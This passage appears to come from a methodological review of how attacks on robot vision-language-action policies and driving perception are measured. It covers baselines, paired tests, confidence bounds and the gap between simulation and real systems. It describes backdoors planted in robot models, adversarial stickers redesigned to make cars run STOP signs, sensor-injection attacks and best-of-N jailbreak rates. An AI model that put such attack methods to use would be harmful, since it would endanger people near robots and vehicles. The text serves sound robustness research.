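| Suite | Clean failure | UADA | UPA | TMA |
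|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 10.1% | 16.0%, +5.9 | 17.2%, +7.1 | 23.6%, +13.5 |
| Spatial | 11.8% | 25.0%, +13.2 | 28.0%, +16.2 | 60.0%, +48.2 |
| Goal | 21.4% | 34.0%, +12.6 | 40.0%, +18.6 | 36.0%, +14.6 |
| Long | 44.5% | 82.8%, +38.3 | 89.0%, +44.5 | 99.0%, +54.5 |
| Average | 22.0% | 39.5%, +17.5 | 43.6%, +21.6 | 54.7%, +32.7 |

On these figures, more than half of UADA's reported successes are failures that SpatialVLA would have had without the attack. TMA still causes many failures, especially on the Spatial and Long suites.

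These estimates are rough because AttackVLA's copy of SpatialVLA may have performed worse than the one its developers tested. AttackVLA's backdoored copies failed in 39% to 43% of episodes without a trigger, and UADA added essentially nothing to that baseline. The backdoors may have made those copies worse, so the baseline is probably too high, but UADA's effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about zero and 17.5 points. Only a clean run of the copy under attack would establish the effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge this problem when discussing BadVLA, warning that failures may arise "either from the attack or from the model's inherent limitations".

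For a sticker, a blank patch is a better baseline than a clean run, like the blank sheet in the kitchen example. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, π0-fast failed in 14.5% of episodes with no patch, 20.8% with a "clean patch" and 58.0% with TMA's patch. If the clean patch lacks only the attack pattern, covering the view accounts for about 6 percentage points and the pattern for about 37. TMA did far less damage to π0-fast in AttackVLA, which is more evidence that AttackVLA's version of the attack suited that model poorly. Covering the view can have a much larger effect on a weaker policy, as the random patches on OpenVLA showed.

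Backdoor tests need a similar control. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants a backdoor by flipping individual bits in a model's stored weights, and reports success separately for clean scenes, scenes with the trigger and scenes with other distracting objects. On the Long suite, the distractors lowered both models' success even before the attack. Without the distractor scenes, a tester might blame the backdoor for failures that any extra object would have caused.

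### Compare the same starts

Suppose a tester runs a policy twice from each of 100 starting states, once with a blank sticker on the table and once with the attack sticker. The policy succeeds 90 times with the blank sticker and 70 times with the attack sticker.

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the blank | 66 | 24 |
| Fails with the blank | 4 | 6 |

The 72 starts with the same outcome both times say nothing about which sticker is worse. McNemar's test uses only the other 28. If the attack sticker were no worse than the blank, a change from success to failure would be as likely as a change the other way, so the 28 changes would behave like coin tosses. The test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4:

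p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + C(28,2) + C(28,3) + C(28,4)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.0002

C(28,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 of the 28 starts. The result, called a p-value, means that if the stickers were equally harmful, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 experiments. It is not the probability that the attack has no effect.

Some researchers use an approximation when many outcomes changed. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, does so when 25 or more changed. The approximation would give about 0.0003 here. The exact version is easy to compute, so there is little reason to approximate.

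The four starts that improved are worth reporting. They may reflect randomness in the simulator or the policy, in which case some of the 24 failures probably do too. The best estimate of the added failure is therefore the difference, 20 points, with an approximate 95% interval of:

20 ± 1.96 × √(24 + 4 − 20²/100) = about 10 to 30 points

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests how policies perform when the scene changes, also reports the share of originally successful episodes that fail after the change. In the sticker example, that share is 24 of 90, or 27%.

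*NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports the counts of changed outcomes as well as p-values, so readers can see how few episodes a result depends on. With 100 starts, a 5-point drop could come from 5 new failures and no new successes (p = 0.06), or from 20 new failures and 15 new successes (p = 0.5). Readers can't distinguish these cases from the averages alone. Jiang and colleagues found the same problem with leaderboard gains.

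McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester runs 20 starts five times each, repeats of the same start will tend to agree, and the p-value may be too small. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) had three pairs per start and relied instead on an interval from 20,000 random resamples of the starts, keeping each start's repeats together.

Testing many attacks also produces false alarms. If a tester tries 20 useless stickers and accepts any with p below 0.05, on average one will seem to work. The Holm correction, which *LIBERO-MAX* uses, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the sticker with p = 0.0002 had the smallest p-value of the 20, its corrected value would be 0.004, still well below 0.05.

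### Small samples and zero violations

A score of 45 successes in 50 episodes looks like 90%, but the true rate could easily be 80% or 95%. The Wilson interval shows this range:

[s + z²/2N ± z × √(s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

Here s is the observed success rate, N is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 successes in 50 episodes, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. *GeoAlign* (2026) reports 7,922 successes in 8,000 LIBERO episodes, with an interval of 98.8% to 99.2%. For 50 successes in 50, Wilson's formula gives 93% to 100%, while the simpler formula in many textbooks gives an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail.

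Safety violations are often rare, so a tester may see none. If N independent episodes contain no violations, the highest true rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a robot completes 10 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 26%. A robot that hits someone in a quarter of its episodes would get through 10 of them without a collision about 6% of the time. It takes 299 episodes without a violation to get the bound below 1%.

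In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to language models and calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 clean trials. More are needed when the trials resemble one another. If 300 episodes come from 30 layouts, with 10 episodes each and a correlation of 0.1 between episodes in the same layout, they give about as much information as 158 independent ones. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 299 safe episodes in one simulated kitchen do not limit the violation rate in another.

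Errors in the damage check can matter more than the sample size. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for their effect:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack makes a robot break a glass in 2% of episodes, and the software detects 90% of breakages but raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless episodes. The measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Running more episodes would reduce random error but not this bias. Subtracting the unattacked rate won't necessarily remove the bias either, because an attack that makes the arm shake may cause more false alarms than the blank sticker does.

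### Search on some episodes and measure on others

The most harmful attack found in a worst-case search usually looks stronger than it is, because the search partly selects for unlucky episodes. Suppose a tester tries 100 stickers that have no effect on a policy with a 20% failure rate, running 10 episodes per sticker. There is a 96% chance that at least one sticker will seem to make the robot fail half the time or more.

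The remedy is to choose the sticker first, then run both it and the blank from new starts that were not used in the search. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, used this design for a cable-routing task. It scored all 15 policies on starting states that were drawn after the last round of data collection and had not appeared in earlier training or tests. If the failure rate with the sticker falls from 50% in the search to 22% on new starts, the tester should report 22%.

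An attacker who can retry has a different kind of advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study that compared one method's 89% success rate, based on the best of 392 responses to each request, with another's 31%, based on a single response. Even if each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

A robot policy that fails in 10% of clean episodes has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20. If a tester gives the attacker 20 tries and counts the attack as successful when the policy fails in any of them, the tester should also run the unattacked policy 20 times. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar baseline on the chat model Llama 2 7B by simply repeating each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study reported 88% for the best jailbreak, although the two studies judged success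 differently.

The number of trials also depends on the claim. If the claim is about how well one particular sticker works, each new episode is a trial. But if it is about how often an attacker with a given budget can find a working sticker, the whole search is one trial, however many episodes it uses. Kaur explains that successive attempts in an adaptive search depend on one another, so the tester has to restart from scratch to get a second trial. Even if five independent searches all fail, a success rate of up to 45% is still plausible. Running the search on a policy with a known weakness also helps, because a search that can't find that weakness provides little evidence about any other policy.

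### A filled-in report

This invented report uses the sticker example. The intervals assume the 100 starts are independent, and a single figure marked "at most" is a one-sided upper bound.

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One printed sticker on the table makes the arm fail more often | |
| Attacker access | No access to the weights; can run a copy of the policy in a simulator | |
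| Search budget | One search: 500 patterns, 4 episodes each | |
| Final trials | 100 new starts, each run once with no sticker, the blank and the attack sticker | |
| Clean score, no sticker | 92 of 100 | 85–96% |
| Score with the blank sticker | 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| Attacked score | 70 of 100 | 60–78% |
| Failure added, compared with the blank | 20 points; 24 starts got worse and 4 got better (p ≈ 0.0002) | 10–30 points |
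| Harm with the blank: glass knocked over | 0 of 100 | At most 3% |
| Harm under attack: glass knocked over | 12 of 100 | 7–20% |
| Attacker's control over the arm | Not tested | |

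## Check whether a simulated attack works on a real system

An attack that works in a simulator can still fail on a real machine. The rest of the machine may correct the error the attack causes in one part, or the simulator may misrepresent the camera, the timing or the physics. Researchers have studied these problems most closely with stickers on STOP signs, and the published findings on whether such attacks work have changed more than once.

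### From a missed sign to the stop line

Many self-driving systems handle a STOP sign in stages. A detector looks for the sign in each camera frame, and a tracker links the detections over time, so the system doesn't lose track of the sign when the detector misses it once. A planner then decides when to brake, and a controller works the brakes. An adversarial sticker targets the detector. The attack's component-level success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign, while its system-level success rate is the share of drives in which the car crosses the stop line.

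Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems in *SoK*. Only 25.4% of the evaluations covered the whole vehicle's behaviour. They also built a simulated driving system to test three published STOP-sign attacks. Its camera took 20 frames a second, and its tracker dropped a sign only after 40 consecutive frames, or 2 seconds, without detecting it. The planner braked at 3.4 metres per second squared.

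Once the tracker has found the sign, an attack that wants the car to drive through without braking has to hide the sign for 2 seconds before the braking point. With v as the speed in metres per second, the sign has to disappear at this distance or earlier:

distance = 2v + v² / (2 × 3.4)

| Speed | Driven in 2 seconds | Braking distance | Sign must disappear by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 8.9 m | 2.9 m | 12 m |
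| 15 mph | 13.4 m | 6.6 m | 20 m |
| 25 mph | 22.4 m | 18.4 m | 41 m |
| 35 mph | 31.3 m | 36.0 m | 67 m |

An attack called ShapeShifter made the car run the stop sign at 10 mph in two of the three versions of the system, but never at 15 mph or above. Its component score did not predict this. Within 10 metres of the sign, ShapeShifter hid the sign in about 91% of frames at 10 mph and nearly 100% at 15 mph, even though it caused violations only at the lower speed. The other two attacks caused no violations at any speed.

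### The 2023 study and the redesigned attacks

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined the same problem with printed signs. They tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector. For each combination, they filmed the sign from the road at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often the detector found it in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a STOP sign and randomly dropped detections of the sign to match the measured rates.

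The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. None caused a violation in 10 runs per setting at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In every case, the car was already tracking the sign when it reached the last point where it could stop in time. At 30 mph, that point is about 15 metres from the line. One attack on the YOLOv3 detector hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but the detector found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

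The highest component score was also misleading. YOLOv2 never detected the sign beyond 20 metres, even without a sticker. Averaged over the nine ranges, it missed the sign 66.4% of the time without the sticker and 71.2% with it, so the sticker raised the miss rate by less than 5 percentage points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned STOP-sign attacks to work against the whole vehicle. First, they changed how often each sign size appeared in training. Earlier attacks were trained on small and large images of the sign equally often, but when a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. Its width doubles between 40 and 20 metres, and doubles again in the next 10. The share of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so they trained the new attacks on sizes in that proportion. Second, they concentrated on the distances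 that matter, from where the detector first detects the sign to the last possible braking point.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden: original, redesigned | Original violations | Redesigned violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

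The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, but either change alone added only 20 to 28 points. Getting the 10% figure required a further adjustment to the attack.

The table leaves out three combinations of attack and speed because Wang, Luo and colleagues included only settings in which the car never ran an unaltered sign. This is puzzling because they report no such violations at any speed in their first experiment.

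The original result of zero violations in ten runs also depended on the set-up, and so few runs leave a true rate of up to about 26% plausible. When the researchers changed the tracker and made the car brake more gently, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A car that brakes gently has to react further from the sign, where this attack works best. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average without any redesign, and in 82% after it was redesigned.

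The study's two main findings are that a high miss rate doesn't imply a traffic violation and that an attacker who considers the whole vehicle can do much better than one who considers only the detector. But both findings come from a simulated car, and the attacker needed full access to the detector.

### Simulated and physical detection traces

Shen and colleagues had earlier checked how closely a simulated drive towards a sign resembles a real one. They printed the ShapeShifter sign, drove towards it 20 times at 10 mph with a phone on the windscreen, and ran one matching drive in the simulator. For each frame, they recorded the detector's confidence score for a STOP sign.

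The correlation between the simulated trace and a physical one averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Shen and colleagues consider this sufficient for testing this type of attack. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack at one low speed. Confidence also tends to change with distance in both settings, so distance may explain some of the correlation, rather than the sticker.

The tracker's output also depends on how long confidence stays below a threshold. Two traces can rise and fall together even if only one stays below the threshold for 40 frames. A tester could compare the longest unbroken run of missed frames in each trace, which shows more directly whether the tracker would drop the sign. But the phone only recorded the approach, so even this comparison doesn't show whether a real automated car would have stopped.

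### Commercial cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks on four car models on sale, from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented. They used STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on what each car could recognise. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed their stickers on two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

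Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, which both hid the STOP sign from the same model of car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Part of the explanation may be how long the cars keep a sign in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas a tracker like the one in the earlier experiments drops a sign after a few seconds.

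Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the one car without lasting memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had lasting memory. The stickers may have transferred badly to software they weren't designed for.

The tests took place on a car park roof at 5 mph, and an attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display the sign at the right time. The tests did not check whether a car would drive through a junction without stopping. Each combination had only three runs, so one that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to 63%.

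### How memory changes the odds

If a car keeps a sign in memory after detecting it once, an attack meant to hide the sign has to succeed in every frame. Suppose the camera takes 50 frames of the sign and the detector misses it in each one with probability 0.9, independently. The chance that it misses the sign in all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An attack with a 90% success rate against the detector alone would almost never hide the sign from this car.

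Independence is unrealistic, however, because successive frames show the same sticker from almost the same angle and in the same light. If the detector misses one frame, it will probably miss the next. Suppose the 50 frames fall into five groups of ten, and the detector misses either all or none of the frames in each group. The chance of missing every frame is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the detector misses either all 50 frames or none, the chance is 90%. An attack with a 90% average miss rate could therefore be useless or very dangerous, depending on how strongly the misses are correlated.

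The 2023 study also has this weakness. Its simulation dropped each detection independently within a distance range, which makes long runs of misses rarer than they may be on a road. The original attacks might have done somewhat better if the simulation had replayed the real sequences of detections and misses.

Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into periods just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in those m periods, then:

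chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five periods and a 50% success rate in each, an attack has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign but a 97% chance of planting a fake one, because the car remembers any sign it detects once. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, so the 6.67% figure is not evidence that those cars resist fake signs.

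Under these formulas, the success rate of one hiding attack on public detectors fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. The formulas again assume that the periods are independent, so they probably make hiding a sign look harder, and planting one look easier, than it really is.

The car's speed also affects whether a hiding attack works. If a sign is visible from 50 metres and the car needs one second to memorise it, a car at 5 mph has about 22 chances to do so, while one at 35 mph has about three. An attack that succeeds in 90% of these one-second periods would hide the sign for the whole approach 9% of the time at 5 mph and 71% of the time at 35 mph. The slow tests on the car park roof may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, low speed instead helped the attack, because their tracker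 dropped the sign after 2 seconds and a slow car left enough time for that to happen.

### Robot arms without a tracker

The lesson about trackers applies only partly to robot arms. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* explains, older robots used separate programs for perception, planning and control, while a VLA combines these functions in one model. It may have no component that stores the mug's last position when the mug is out of view, so one altered image can directly change the next movement.

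Many VLAs also plan several movements from a single image. Suppose a robot takes a new image once every ten steps. A flash of light that lasts one randomly chosen step has a 10% chance of spoiling an image, but if it does, it affects all ten movements planned from it. A tester who attacks every frame in a simulator would miss this effect of timing.

A wrong movement doesn't always cause damage, such as a broken mug, because the arm may correct its course or a safety controller may stop it. Joint sensors can also help, since they measure the arm's position even when the camera doesn't show it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses agreement between vision and the robot's measurements of its own position as a defence. A tester should therefore follow an attack from the altered image to the chosen action, the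 gripper's path and finally the effect on the object.

Cars are moving in the same direction. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA that explains its decisions, in 1,996 scenarios with sensor noise, extreme lighting and fog, and found that the consistency of its explanations was a good indicator of whether its planned path was reliable. These disturbances were natural, but a sudden change of explanation might also help reveal an attack. It would be risky to assume that such a model remembers a STOP sign as reliably as a separate tracker does.

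### Attacks on real cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that send light, sound or radio interference into a robot's sensors. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the VLA and can switch the attack on and off. The researchers based their simulated attacks on recordings of real effects or on effects documented in earlier work. They searched for effective attack settings in LIBERO, then tried them on a physical Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone.

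| Attack | What happens to the sensor | How the simulation represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | Strong light saturates the camera | A recorded laser pattern laid over the image |
| Light projection | A projector puts a false image in view | A recorded projection laid over the image |
| Laser colour strips | A flickering laser colours some rows of the image | Coloured stripes |
| Electromagnetic interference | The camera loses rows or joins parts of different frames | Purple stripes, or a cut and shifted image |
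| Ultrasound on the camera | The image stabiliser reacts to motion that isn't there | Three kinds of blur |
| Ultrasound on the microphone | Noise drowns out the user's command | An instruction that reads "None" |
| Laser or ultrasound on the microphone | The robot hears an extra command | Extra text that tells the robot not to move |

Lu, Chen and colleagues tested four VLAs and found all of them vulnerable, though how vulnerable depended on the attack, the model and the task. They report that the physical experiments confirmed the simulated findings. The simulated attacks are more realistic than freely chosen pixel changes, because each edit imitates something that a device can do to a sensor. The simulation is least realistic for the microphone attacks, because replacing the text assumes that the speech-recognition software outputs exactly the words the attacker intends.

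*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) compares clean and attacked trials of an undefended policy, OpenVLA, on a physical arm. The researchers mounted a printed 18-centimetre square patch in the arm's workspace and ran 50 trials per condition. With the patch in place, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

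These drops are too large to be due to chance, and the patch affected the robot through a real camera. However, the patch stood on a rigid support and faced the camera almost directly, which favours the attacker. Testing a blank board of the same size would show how much of the drop came from the patch's pattern.

### A defence that worked only in simulation

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked SmolVLA, a small VLA, with an ordinary coloured spotlight. Their software searched for the brightness, colour, height and beam width that most disrupted the model in LIBERO. They ran 500 episodes per suite, then tested the attack on a physical arm.

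| Policy and test | Clean success | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, LIBERO Spatial | 81.2% | 0% |
| Undefended, LIBERO Object | 89.4% | 0% |
| Undefended, LIBERO Long | 58.4% | 0% |
| Trained with random colours, LIBERO Spatial | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| Trained with random colours, LIBERO Object | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Trained with random colours, LIBERO Long | 50.2% | 47.2% |

Random spotlight settings alone reduced the undefended policy's success rate to between 7.8% and 22.4%, so most of the drop didn't require a careful search. Training with randomly altered colours seemed to solve the problem with almost no downside.

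On the real arm, the robot had to choose between a red ball and a blue one. Even with normal lighting, the policies trained with random colours succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the undefended SmolVLA. They had learned to ignore colour. This did not show up in LIBERO because its tasks rarely require colour. One of these policies still succeeded in up to 90.5% of LIBERO episodes with black-and-white images.

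Watanabe and colleagues then varied brightness and saturation during training, but not hue. The version trained this way succeeded in 95.0% of normal trials on the colour task and 88.8% of attacked ones. With 80 trials in each condition, the difference is five successes and could be due to chance. The researchers also tried several simulated attacks on the real arm and picked the most effective, so the test included at least some search on hardware.

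The error here was in the defence's apparent downside, not in the attack's success rate. Simulation can also overstate how well an attack works, as it did for one of the backdoors in AttackVLA's arm trials. SimplerEnv's scores closely match those of real robots when there is no attack, but that match wouldn't have ruled out either error.

### Risks that simulation leaves out

A simulator can make an attack look less harmful than it would be on a real system, although people often worry about the opposite. LIBERO turns off shadows and reflections by default, so Watanabe and colleagues had to turn them on to test their spotlight. With the default settings, a tester might have underestimated the harm from the light.

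Sensor faults are another gap between simulation and real systems. A tester can add the effects of these faults to the simulated images, as Lu, Chen and colleagues did, but only if someone has already observed those effects on hardware.

Some simulators also use unrealistic timing. In the *AD²* experiments, for example, CARLA paused until the policy responded, but a real car at 35 mph travels about 3 metres during a 0.2-second delay. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

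In Shen and colleagues' review, only 11.1% of the attacks on driving systems used software or networks, compared with more than half in a similar review of drones. They name two channels that nobody in the field had studied at the time: updates to a car's detailed road map, and the link a remote operator uses to take control. A STOP-sign test can't show what happens if an attacker deletes the sign from the map or takes over the operator's link.

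### How vehicle rules judge virtual tests

Regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer offers simulated drives as evidence that an automated vehicle is safe. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which the EU adopted in 2022 for the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a method for assessing the credibility of virtual tests. It covers five properties of the simulation:

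- capability: what it can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment

UN guidelines on validating automated driving use the same five. The manufacturer has to document how it built and checked the simulation, compare its results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

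This approach suits security testing because it evaluates a simulator for a particular use. A simulator may predict braking distances to within half a metre and still render laser stripes or blurred images incorrectly. Evidence that it models braking accurately would support a claim about stopping for a visible pedestrian, but not a claim that the car resists a camera attack. The second claim would also need trials of the attack on a physical vehicle.
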